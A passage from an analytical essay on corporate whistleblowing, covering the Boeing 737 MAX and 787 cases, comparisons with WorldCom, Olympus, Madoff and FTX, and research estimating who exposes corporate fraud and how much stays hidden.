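After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software repair. In December 2018 the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. In February 2019 its staff concluded in a draft review that Boeing had broken no rules in certifying the software.

The day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify any action. By 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed the FAA how closely the two flight paths matched. It also presented evidence from the wreckage that the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS can activate. The FAA grounded the MAX that afternoon.

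Without the second crash, the MAX would almost certainly have kept flying until Boeing finished its repair. Foreign regulators acted sooner than the FAA on less evidence, and they protected more passengers, since American airlines had only 74 of the 387 aircraft in service. But they also acted because of the crash, and Boeing's data would probably have led the FAA to ground the aircraft at about the same time even if foreign regulators had not.

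Dominic Gates of the *Seattle Times* sent Boeing and the FAA detailed questions about the safety analysis of MCAS a few days before the Ethiopian crash. His article appeared a week after it. Had the crash come a month or two later, the newspaper might have exposed the MAX's safety problems first, as the *Financial Times* exposed the fraud at Wirecard.

Insiders had little effect until the 737 MAX was grounded. None of them had publicly described the flaw in MCAS before the first crash. Afterwards they gave Congress documents and explanations that outsiders would have struggled to get. More than 50 whistleblowers contributed to a separate inquiry into the FAA, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Committee's FAA Investigation Report* (2020). In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened the FAA's control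 over designees. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Releases Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee from 2021, credited whistleblowers with "invaluable insight" in drafting the act.

*Whistleblower report* (Gates, 2021) describes how that 2021 report drew on seven named whistleblowers from Boeing, the engine maker GE and the FAA, who alleged fundamental problems with safety oversight. Some said that designees had come under pressure to approve designs that might not comply with the rules. In a survey of the FAA's safety organisation that ended in February 2020, 49 per cent of respondents agreed that they did not report safety concerns because nobody would address them. Only a quarter of staff responded, and discontented staff may have been more likely to do so. Still, a Boeing insider who thought of going to the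 FAA had some reason to doubt that it would address their concerns.

### John Barnett and the aviation whistleblower law

Since 2000, a law known as AIR21 has protected American aviation workers who report violations of air-safety rules to their employer or the federal government. A worker who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. The worker must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Either side can take the case to an administrative judge, who can order the employer to reinstate the worker and make up lost pay.

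AIR21 offers no reward like the one Tyler Shultz sought from the SEC, and it does not protect employees who leak to a newspaper. Congress wrote it mainly for airlines and their contractors, but the 2020 act explicitly extended it to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. *How Many Whistleblowers Does it Take to Make Flying Safe?* (2022), a post on the law-firm blog Fraud Fighters, links this change to the disclosures about the MAX.

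John Barnett worked for Boeing for about three decades and was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that builds the 787. He told his managers, and later the FAA and the press, that workers left sharp metal slivers near flight-control wiring, that the factory had lost track of defective parts, and that a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems in one test had failed. Boeing denied that any of this made its aircraft unsafe.

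The FAA confirmed part of Barnett's account. In 2017 it found that the factory could not locate at least 53 defective parts, and told Boeing to correct the problem. It also required Boeing to clear metal shavings from aircraft before delivery. Boeing acknowledged that some oxygen bottles from a supplier had failed to discharge properly, and said it had kept them out of its aircraft. Barnett feared that lost parts had ended up on airliners, but nobody has shown that one ended up on a particular aircraft.

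Barnett alleged that managers had marked down his performance, blocked his transfers and made his working life so hostile that he retired early in 2017. Boeing denied retaliating. He filed a complaint under AIR21 that year, and after the Labor Department's investigators dismissed it, he took it to an administrative judge. The case was still undecided in March 2024, when he died in Charleston during a week of giving evidence. The county coroner ruled his death a suicide. The police found no sign that anyone else was involved and closed their investigation that May. His family then sued Boeing, claiming that its treatment of him had caused the distress that led to his death. Boeing settled in 2025, so no court ruled on that claim.

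A law that can restore someone's job offers little protection if they wait seven years for a ruling on retaliation and reach retirement age before a judge hears the case.

### Sam Salehpour, Joshua Dean and disputes over quality

Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, took his concerns about the 787 to the FAA in January 2024 and made them public that April, in the *New York Times* and then before a Senate subcommittee. Workers build the 787's fuselage by joining large sections, which rarely fit perfectly. Where a gap exceeds 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, they are supposed to fill it with a thin spacer. Salehpour said they had forced the sections together before measuring the gaps. This would make a gap look acceptable while leaving stress in the joint, which could crack after years of flights.

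Boeing's engineers replied that they had put a 787 fuselage through 165,000 simulated flights, nearly four times its design life of 44,000, without finding fatigue damage. They said inspections of almost 700 aircraft in service had found none either. This is good evidence, though not conclusive. The laboratory test applies only to aircraft whose joints resemble those of the test fuselage, and Salehpour disputed that resemblance. The inspections covered joints on aircraft in service, but most of those aircraft were early in their working lives.

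Boeing had stopped delivering 787s for much of 2021 and 2022 because of gaps in the fuselage, so Salehpour and Boeing disagreed mainly about how dangerous the gaps were and whether Boeing had fixed the process. The FAA opened an investigation. Salehpour also said that managers had threatened him and moved him to another aircraft programme after he complained. Boeing said it did not tolerate retaliation.

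Joshua Dean worked as a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier in Kansas that made the 737's fuselage. He said he reported in October 2022 that holes had been wrongly drilled in the bulkhead that seals the rear of the cabin. Spirit fired him in April 2023 for missing a different defect, and he complained to the Labor Department that this was a pretext. In August 2023 Boeing and Spirit publicly acknowledged the misdrilled holes. This confirmed the defect, but not his account of why Spirit fired him. Dean died in hospital on 30 April 2024 from what his family said was a sudden, severe infection.

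### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as recounted in Value the Markets' *Experts say Boeing's steps to improve safety culture have helped*, bolts that should have held the panel were missing after repairs at Renton, the factory Pierson had warned about.

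In its final report in 2025, the NTSB said that workers had removed the panel to reach damaged rivets without recording the removal, and that nobody had put the four bolts back. It blamed Boeing for not giving staff adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated failures in how it documented removed parts. Pierson had written in 2018 that tired staff were bypassing established procedures. The accident, more than five years later, does not prove that he was right about any particular aircraft, but it involved the kind of mistake he had predicted.

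Seven weeks after the blowout, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 act reported on Boeing's safety culture. ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* says the panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed over 4,000 pages of documents. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and workers, and that employees who check aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems safely.

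Boeing had by then reorganised how it managed its designees. According to a summary of *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), the panel concluded that this had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities to retaliate against designees, particularly in decisions about pay and the order of layoffs. A manager could punish a designee with a poor ranking, without firing them. The FAA announced in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone.

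As in 2019, an accident led to changes that insiders' complaints had not. In 2018 Pierson had asked Boeing to pause production. In January 2024 the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, well below the rate that had worried him. The blowout also seems to have encouraged more people to come forward. The FAA said it received more than 100 whistleblower reports about Boeing in the first five months of 2024, compared with about a dozen in all of 2023. Some of these reports may have repeated what was already in the news, but the staff who sent them had more reason to think that somebody would listen.

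### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS, and agreed the same day to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. The only person the department prosecuted was Mark Forkner, the 737's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

After the door-plug accident, the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the case that November. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the victims' families and safety improvements. The new agreement also let Boeing again choose who checks its work, this time a compliance consultant.

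Families of the victims tried to revive the prosecution, but in March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Justice Department had not violated their rights (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

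Shareholders did better at first. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed them to sue Boeing's directors over the crashes, partly because the board had lacked a committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Suits over the door plug have gone worse for them. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that shareholders could not sue as a class over claims that Boeing had overstated its commitment to safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). In August Boeing won dismissal of another suit that sought to hold its directors and officers responsible for the problems that led to the blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

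## The four cases compared, with four others that test the pattern

At all four companies, insiders first reported the wrongdoing to the leaders responsible or to people who answered to them, and none of these first reports stopped it. The time row below shows the time from the earliest recorded objection by an insider until the company had to stop the practice or remove someone responsible.

| | Theranos | Wirecard | Enron | Boeing (737 MAX) |
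|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel | Laboratory managers and Holmes | An in-house lawyer, then head office | Senior executives, later Lay | Colleagues and managers |
| Who controlled it | Holmes | Marsalek, who took over the inquiry | Skilling and Fastow, later Lay | Managers of the MAX programme |
| Retaliation | Legal threats, private investigators | Forced resignation, bad references | Transfers; Fastow wanted Watkins fired | Pierson reported none; staff on the 787 alleged some |
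| First outside recipient | New York's health department | *Financial Times* | None before the bankruptcy, apart from a contact at the auditor | FAA and NTSB, after the second crash |
| Independent verification | CMS inspectors | KPMG, then two Philippine banks | Powers committee, once Enron was failing | Flight data and wreckage |
| First warning to forced change | About three years, to July 2016 | Roughly two and a half years, to June 2020 | About two years, to October 2001 | Two to three years, to March 2019 |
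| Decisive actor | CMS for patients, the *Journal* for investors | *Financial Times*, then the auditors | Creditors | No one person or body; the second crash made regulators act |

The length of each wait depends on where the count starts, although the waits look very similar. Only nine weeks passed between Watkins's meeting with Lay and Fastow's removal, and nine months between Pierson's first email and the grounding of the MAX.

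Harsh retaliation did not keep the wrongdoing hidden longer. The bad references Wirecard gave Gill helped drive him to the press, whereas Lay's promise to look into Watkins's concerns helped keep her from going outside Enron. A leader who wants to contain a report may do better with courtesy than with threats, at least while the whistleblower still trusts them.

These cases suggest that a report works when it reaches someone the accused leader does not control, who checks it and has some power to act on what they find. If so, whether the recipient is inside or outside the company should matter much less. But an idea drawn from four cases will fit those cases, so it needs testing on others.

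### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. Its largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. In 2001 it began recording some of these costs as assets called "prepaid capacity". Companies deduct an expense from profit at once but spread the cost of an asset over several years, so the change made WorldCom look far more profitable than it was.

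Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom, which reported partly to Scott Sullivan, the finance chief who had directed the false entries. According to Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), who investigated the fraud for WorldCom's board, her team first heard of prepaid capacity on 29 May 2002. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit, but she carried on and took the matter to Max Bobbitt, a director, and to KPMG, the new outside auditor. On 17 June WorldCom's controller, David Myers, admitted that he had nothing to support the entries. Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off telling the audit committee, and Bobbitt refused. The committee met on 20 and 24 June, and the company fired Sullivan. It disclosed the false entries on 25 June, less than four weeks after Cooper's team first heard of prepaid capacity.

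An earlier objection had failed. In 2000 Steven Brabbs, a finance director in England, questioned an entry that cut his unit's costs by $33.6 million. He complained to head office, raised it when he presented his results to the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, and told Arthur Andersen, then the auditor. Myers reprimanded him for telling Andersen, and the fraud went on for another 20 months. Brabbs had a weaker case than Cooper because he had seen only one fairly small entry and thought it might be legitimate.

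Cooper's timing was also luckier. Ebbers had resigned that April, and KPMG had no earlier approvals to defend. Even so, some directors found Sullivan's explanation reasonable and suspected that KPMG did not understand the industry. Without an auditor willing to contradict him, she might have lost the argument.

### Olympus

The whistleblower at Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and endoscopes, was its chief executive, Michael Woodford. He questioned a $687 million advisory fee on a $2.2 billion takeover, according to Digital Imaging Reporter. The fee was about 31 per cent of the price, whereas advisers on large deals usually earn one or two per cent. The board dismissed him on 14 October 2011, barely two weeks after he became chief executive, according to Reuters' *Olympus scandal wiki*. The company cited differences over management, but an outside committee that later investigated Olympus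 found that the board had responded to his questions "by dismissing him without any investigation", as quoted in GlobalCapital's *Olympus fraud reflects poorly on Japan's governance*.

Woodford went to the press. Olympus's shares lost more than half their value, its chairman resigned within two weeks, and the company then admitted that it had hidden losses. The Tokyo Stock Exchange had given it until 14 December to file its overdue earnings, Jamaica Observer (2011) reported, and the company was at risk of delisting. It filed corrected reports for the previous five years on that day, according to *Remarks by Shozaburo Jimi, Minister of State for Financial Services* (2011).

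Woodford's rank did not protect him inside the company. Olympus had no controlling shareholder, as The Shashi's *The loss-hiding accounts and the ousting of President Woodford* points out, so its directors were free to investigate the chairman, but they removed Woodford instead. His rank probably helped him a good deal outside the company. The Japanese magazine *Facta* had published allegations against Olympus that July without forcing any change, but the sudden dismissal of a chief executive is news in itself, and investors could react to it before anyone had confirmed his claims.

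### Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a competing firm, had never worked for Madoff, so he was not a whistleblower by Near and Miceli's definition. He and three colleagues used only public information. At the hearing published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), Markopolos testified that Madoff's reported returns rose in an almost straight line and that his supposed strategy needed several times as many index options as existed. Markopolos first warned the SEC in May 2000, estimating the fraud at $3 billion to $7 billion. When Madoff confessed in December 2008, Madoff himself estimated it at $50 billion.

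The SEC was independent of Madoff and could demand records from him and from others. Its inspector general, Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints from 1992 onwards. The agency carried out two investigations and three examinations of Madoff's investment business, but never verified his trades with an independent third party:

- In 1992 examiners wanted records from the depository that holds American securities, but got them from Madoff instead of the depository.
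- Examiners later drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulatory association for trading data. They never sent it, and said the data would have taken too long to review.
- Enforcement staff asked the same association whether Madoff held options on a particular date. It said he did not, and they took no further steps.

Kotz concluded that the staff would probably have exposed the scheme if they had completed any of these checks. The unfinished checks did harm because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined him.

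Staff have to ignore many of the thousands of tips the agency receives each year, but they had already opened these inquiries. Kotz found no evidence that improper ties influenced the work or that senior officials interfered. Deference may explain some of the failure. A senior examiner reminded a junior colleague that Madoff was "very well-connected", according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled*.

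The press did not make up for the SEC's failure. Articles in two publications questioned Madoff's returns in 2001, and a member of Markopolos's team wrote one of them. According to *Time*, Markopolos also approached a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, which later exposed Theranos, but its editors never approved an investigation.

### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange controlled by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. Several insiders objected to how he ran the group, and FTX paid some of them large sums. Cleary (2024), in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*, reports that the bankrupt group's lawyers found settlements worth more than $25 million with seven people who had complained of wrongdoing. FTX had kept no record of complaints, so the lawyers had to use severance agreements to trace those complaints. They concluded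 that FTX's in-house counsel had not properly investigated the claims.

FTX paid one employee $1.8 million after less than two months in a job with a salary of $200,000 a year. It then hired the employee's lawyers for five years at more than $200,000 a month, and before the bankruptcy they produced one three-page memorandum. An executive wrote to Bankman-Fried that the group was misleading regulators and investors. An FTX lawyer suggested that the executive apologise, and he left with a settlement worth more than $16 million. Another complainant alleged that FTX was mixing customers' money with its own, which was the core of the fraud. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked into the allegation.

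In May 2022, an employee of LedgerX, an FTX subsidiary, noticed that FTX's code gave Alameda special treatment, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Workers Knew of Alameda 'Backdoor' Long Before Collapse*. CoinDesk's *FTX Employees Knew About the Backdoor to Alameda Months Before Collapse* (2023) reports that the concern reached Nishad Singh, a senior engineer involved in the fraud, and that nobody fixed the problem. That August, FTX fired LedgerX's chief risk officer, who had passed the concern on, but accounts of the reason conflict.

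On 2 November 2022, *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur* (Allison, 2022) described a private balance sheet showing that Alameda had $14.6 billion of assets, much of it in FTT, a token that FTX had created. Binance, a rival exchange, then announced that it would sell its FTT (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Speculation emerges around Alameda Research and FTX solvency; Binance liquidates holdings*). Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX collapsed nine days after the story, according to CoinDesk (2023).

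The customers were decisive, much as the creditors were at Enron. Customers can check whether their deposits are still there by asking for them back, without needing an accountant. If an employee leaked the balance sheet, that person achieved more than everyone who had complained internally.

### Independence, checking and founder control

The next table compares eight reports from seven of the companies. Enron is missing because Watkins's memo reached no independent recipient before the bankruptcy.

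| Report | Route | Was the recipient independent of the accused? | Did the recipient check the claim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper to WorldCom's audit committee | Internal | Yes | Yes, with KPMG | Disclosure within weeks |
| Woodford to Olympus's board | Internal | No | No | Dismissal |
| Pierson to Boeing's board | Internal | Partly; the chief executive chaired it | No | No reply |
| Insiders to FTX's executives and lawyers | Internal | No | No | Settlements and departures |
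| Cheung to CMS | External | Yes | Yes | Sanctions on the laboratory |
| Gill to the *Financial Times* | External | Yes | Yes | An outside audit, then collapse |
| Anonymous source to BaFin | External | Yes | Not effectively | BaFin pursued the critics |
| Markopolos to the SEC | External | Yes | No | None until Madoff confessed |

One of the four internal reports led to change, as did two of the four external ones, a difference too small to mean much. The clearer pattern is that all three reports that an independent recipient checked led to change, and none of the others did. BaFin and the SEC were independent of the companies and had legal powers that no newspaper has, but they did not use those powers to test the claims.

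Recipients may check the reports they already find convincing, in which case checking is partly a sign of good evidence. Cooper had the accounting entries and Gill had the forged contracts. But Markopolos's options argument was also strong, and anyone could have tested it against published figures.

Three of the eight leaders had founder control: Holmes, Bankman-Fried and Madoff, who owned his firm. No director could have fired them as WorldCom's board fired Sullivan. Change came from a regulator and the press at Theranos, from customers at FTX, and from a shortage of money at Madoff's firm. Founder control therefore seems to have prevented change through the board without saving the leader in the end. Boards could force change where ownership was dispersed, but those of Olympus, Enron and Boeing did not act on the warnings they received.

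Founder control may have more effect on whether a company survives, although survival probably depends more on how much of the business was real. Theranos, FTX and Madoff's firm, which their founders controlled, all closed, while Olympus and WorldCom carried on under new leaders. But Enron and Wirecard failed without founder control, and Madoff's investment business had almost nothing worth saving. An insider who expects a report to lead to new leadership rather than the end of the company has less reason to fear for colleagues' jobs.

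### What eight cases cannot show

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. WorldCom shows that internal channels sometimes work even when the report implicates a senior executive, and Madoff shows that a regulator can receive a correct, detailed warning and still miss the fraud. Neither case shows how often these things happen.

The selection effect makes internal channels look less effective than they are, and outsiders more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies each receive a serious internal report. Sixty deal with it quietly, 30 suppress it for good, and ten suppress it until an outsider exposes them. Internal channels therefore worked in 60 of the 100 cases, and outsiders in ten of the remaining 40. But only the ten exposed companies become famous, and anyone who studied only those would conclude that internal channels always fail and outsiders always succeed.

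The close match between checking and results is also suspect, because the eight reports weren't chosen at random and anyone classifying them already knows how each case ended. If three successes were distributed at random among the eight, there would be a 1 in 56 chance of their falling on exactly the three reports that an independent recipient checked, but that calculation doesn't account for either problem. Adding Salehpour's complaint about the 787, which the FAA did investigate, would make the match less exact.

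Some of the evidence is one-sided too. Beresford and his colleagues could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or Myers, and Cleary relied largely on investigations by lawyers for the bankrupt companies, which were suing several of the people involved.

Financial pressure is another possible explanation for when the frauds ended, because it makes a fraud harder to sustain whether or not anyone has reported it. Falling share prices made Enron's Raptors impossible to repair, and WorldCom's false entries grew as its industry declined. Markopolos believed that without the 2008 financial crisis, Madoff's fraud could easily have reached $100 billion.

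## Who brings corporate fraud to light in large samples

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines how every reported fraud case at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 came to light. Employees exposed more cases than any other outside or independent group, but only 17 per cent of those that the company had not revealed itself.

### How the study identified who exposed each fraud

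Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 class actions that shareholders had brought under federal securities law. American law firms sue almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so such a list should omit few important frauds at large companies. The many suits without merit are a bigger problem. The researchers kept the 501 suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped those that courts had dismissed, those that had settled for less than $3 million, and some in which management was not the alleged culprit. This left 216 cases. The frauds in them remain alleged, because the companies settled before a verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

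For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had set off the exposure. A law student and at least one of the three researchers classified every case independently, and a year later the researchers reclassified them all without looking at the first results. They credited the media only when a story attributed its information to no other source, named or unnamed. A story based on leaked documents would therefore count for employees if it mentioned the leak, but for the press if the reporter hid the source completely, so the employees' share is probably too low.

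The researchers used a special rule for short sellers, who have good reasons to hide their part in exposing a company. If bets against a company's shares had risen far above their usual level in the three months before news of the fraud, short sellers got the credit, even if someone else appeared to have exposed it. This raised their total from 5 cases to 22. The rule is generous, since traders may bet against a company because they have heard that someone else is about to expose it.

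Whoever starts the exposure of a fraud may not be the decisive actor. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Watkins, with starting the exposure of Enron. Their classification does not include the creditors who brought the company down.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The table breaks down the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines, with a cap so that a few very large cases like Enron do not dominate the results.

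| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
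| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Auditors and the SEC, who are supposed to look for fraud, together exposed the same number of frauds as employees did. Banks exposed none. Dyck and colleagues reported somewhat different shares in their 2007 working paper, with employees exposing 19 per cent of frauds, industry regulators 16 and the media 14. Differences of a few points between groups therefore mean little, but employees came first in both versions.

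The press did much better in large cases. This may be because journalists pursue the biggest stories, although heavy coverage could also push up settlements and inflate the weighted figure. Of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers exposed, the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times* exposed ten. Specialist newsletters exposed a few other frauds, including one at the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb that the *Cancer Letter* reported.

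Exposing a fraud also seems to help a journalist's career. Within a year, 18 per cent of the journalists who had exposed a fraud had moved to a better job and none to a worse one. Among colleagues in similar posts, 10 per cent had moved up and 12 per cent down. The first group included only 17 journalists, and they may have been better reporters to begin with. If the reward for this work is fame, reporters have much less reason to investigate a company that few readers have heard of. Theranos and Wirecard were both celebrated when newspapers exposed them.

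### Inside information and money

To find out what made a group more likely to expose a fraud, Dyck and colleagues treated each case as if any of the ten groups could have exposed it, and estimated how much each group's circumstances affected its chances. Most employees and auditors who exposed frauds had used information from inside the company. Groups without such access were about 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud. When the researchers gave larger frauds more weight, this effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the effort needed to get information matters less when more is at stake.

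This is a rough association, because employees and auditors differ from the other eight groups in many ways besides access. Access was clearly not enough for auditors. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud someone else exposed. Andersen faced the same pressure from Enron, and removed Bass from Enron's business after Enron complained.

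The evidence on whether financial rewards encourage whistleblowing comes mainly from health care. A whistleblower who wins a *qui tam* suit, the kind Rosendorff considered at Theranos, receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Because the government pays for much of health care, employees in that industry have a better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41 per cent), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 per cent). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

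The researchers considered other explanations for the health-care result. They found no tendency for employees to speak up more in closely regulated industries generally. They also considered whether health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, which would let staff see more of what executives do. Employees did expose fewer frauds in industries with more layers, but accounting for this hardly changed the health-care result.

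Rewards might also encourage baseless accusations. The filters removed 13 of the 30 health-care suits among the original 501 (43%), compared with 272 of the 471 in other industries (58%). That is only indirect evidence against this concern, since these were shareholders' suits and not complaints by employees.

The comparison between industries is more persuasive than a simple correlation, and money probably encourages some people to report. But the comparison rests on seven cases, some of which involved other motives. Weston Smith, a vice-president at the hospital company HealthSouth, filed no suit for a reward and received a 27-month sentence. The doctors who exposed problems at PhyCor, which managed medical practices, may have wanted better working conditions. Three *qui tam* cases in the sample had paid rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but only after five to ten years.

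Most employees had no such prospect. Ten of the employees or employee groups in the sample never revealed their names. Of those who did, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees more protection, the share of frauds they exposed fell from 18 per cent to 13, while the share auditors exposed rose from 6 per cent to 24. The fall in the employees' share was too small to rule out chance, and only 38 cases came after the act. Congress also changed the rules for auditors and the SEC at the same time, so the figures do not show the effect of protection alone.

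### How much fraud stays hidden

All of these shares describe frauds that somebody exposed. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds were never exposed. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron, all of these companies had to find new auditors, who were afraid of inheriting another scandal. Journalists, short sellers and investors also examined Andersen's former clients more closely than other companies.

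Suppose a fraction $f$ of companies were committing fraud before the scandal, and people normally detect a fraction $d$ of it. The observed rate of fraud among companies with other auditors is $f \times d$. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the observed rate there is $f$. Dividing the first rate by the second gives $d$.

The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, using four measures of misconduct. The counts below are calculated from their published totals and ratios.

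| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors detected | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections to accounts, apart from clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Class actions for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

They trust the first two measures most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not, for example, a secret agreement to fix prices. Combining those two measures gives a detection rate of 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means about two frauds in three go undetected.

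In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.39 per cent of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

$$\frac{3.39\%}{0.332} \approx 10.2\%$$

So about one large company in ten was committing securities fraud in a given year. Dyck and colleagues give a range of 7 to 14 per cent. The calculation applies a detection rate for accounting problems to a broader class of fraud. Using the ratio for securities class actions, 0.47, would give about 7 per cent.

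The estimate assumes that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients, and that those clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud. If the scrutiny missed some, the study underestimates how much fraud stays hidden. With only 80 per cent exposed, the true detection rate would be about 0.27, and almost 13 per cent of companies would have been committing fraud. The study overestimates hidden fraud if Andersen's clients were more dishonest from the start. Had they been one and a half times as likely as other companies to commit fraud, the detection rate would be 0.5.

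Dyck and colleagues tested the second possibility with eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. None showed significantly more misconduct among Andersen's clients after they adjusted for industry and size. They compared the two groups again for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that were coming anyway, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to find by then.

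This is the strongest causal evidence in these studies, because the companies did not choose to have their auditor collapse. It indicates that closer scrutiny exposes fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden. It does not show how many of the hidden frauds insiders had already reported to managers who buried the reports. The exact rate of one in three is much less certain, and it comes from a period before Sarbanes-Oxley had taken full effect.

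### Penalties, lawsuits and internal reports

An insider can affect enforcement even without being the first to expose a fraud. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared American enforcement actions for false financial reporting with government records of employees' allegations. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and employees paid larger penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

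These associations may not be causal, because employees may be more willing to report the most serious frauds, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. According to JD Supra, a draft of the study allowed for the number and type of violations and attributed more than $16 billion in extra penalties, across 145 actions, to whistleblowers' help. Another draft put the figure at about $21 billion, so the estimate depends on the method. The draft that JD Supra describes also found that whistleblowers lengthened investigations and enforcement by ten months on average, possibly because they gave regulators more to investigate.

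The study covers only cases in which the authorities acted, so it can't show how often they ignore a good report, as the SEC did with Markopolos's warnings about Madoff. It is more useful for judging how much insiders' evidence helps a regulator than how likely the regulator is to act on it.

Internal reports are harder to study because companies keep them private. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, got access to nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies through a firm that runs reporting systems. Sarbanes-Oxley requires listed companies to have such a system, but the researchers found large differences in how companies used their systems, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*.

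Stubben and Welch counted an internal reporting system as active if more employees used it, their reports gave more detail, and managers followed up on them, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Companies with active systems later faced fewer lawsuits. The researchers write in NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* that these companies also paid less in settlements. NAVEX supplied the data and sells reporting systems, so it has an interest in the result.

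The simplest explanation is that managers learn of problems early and correct them. If so, a company that receives many reports may be healthier than one that receives none, because silence can mean that employees expect no response. But well-run companies probably have both trusting employees and fewer lawsuits, regardless of their reporting system. A company can also have few lawsuits despite wrongdoing. FTX, for example, kept complaints out of court by paying the people who made them, so it would have looked good by this measure.

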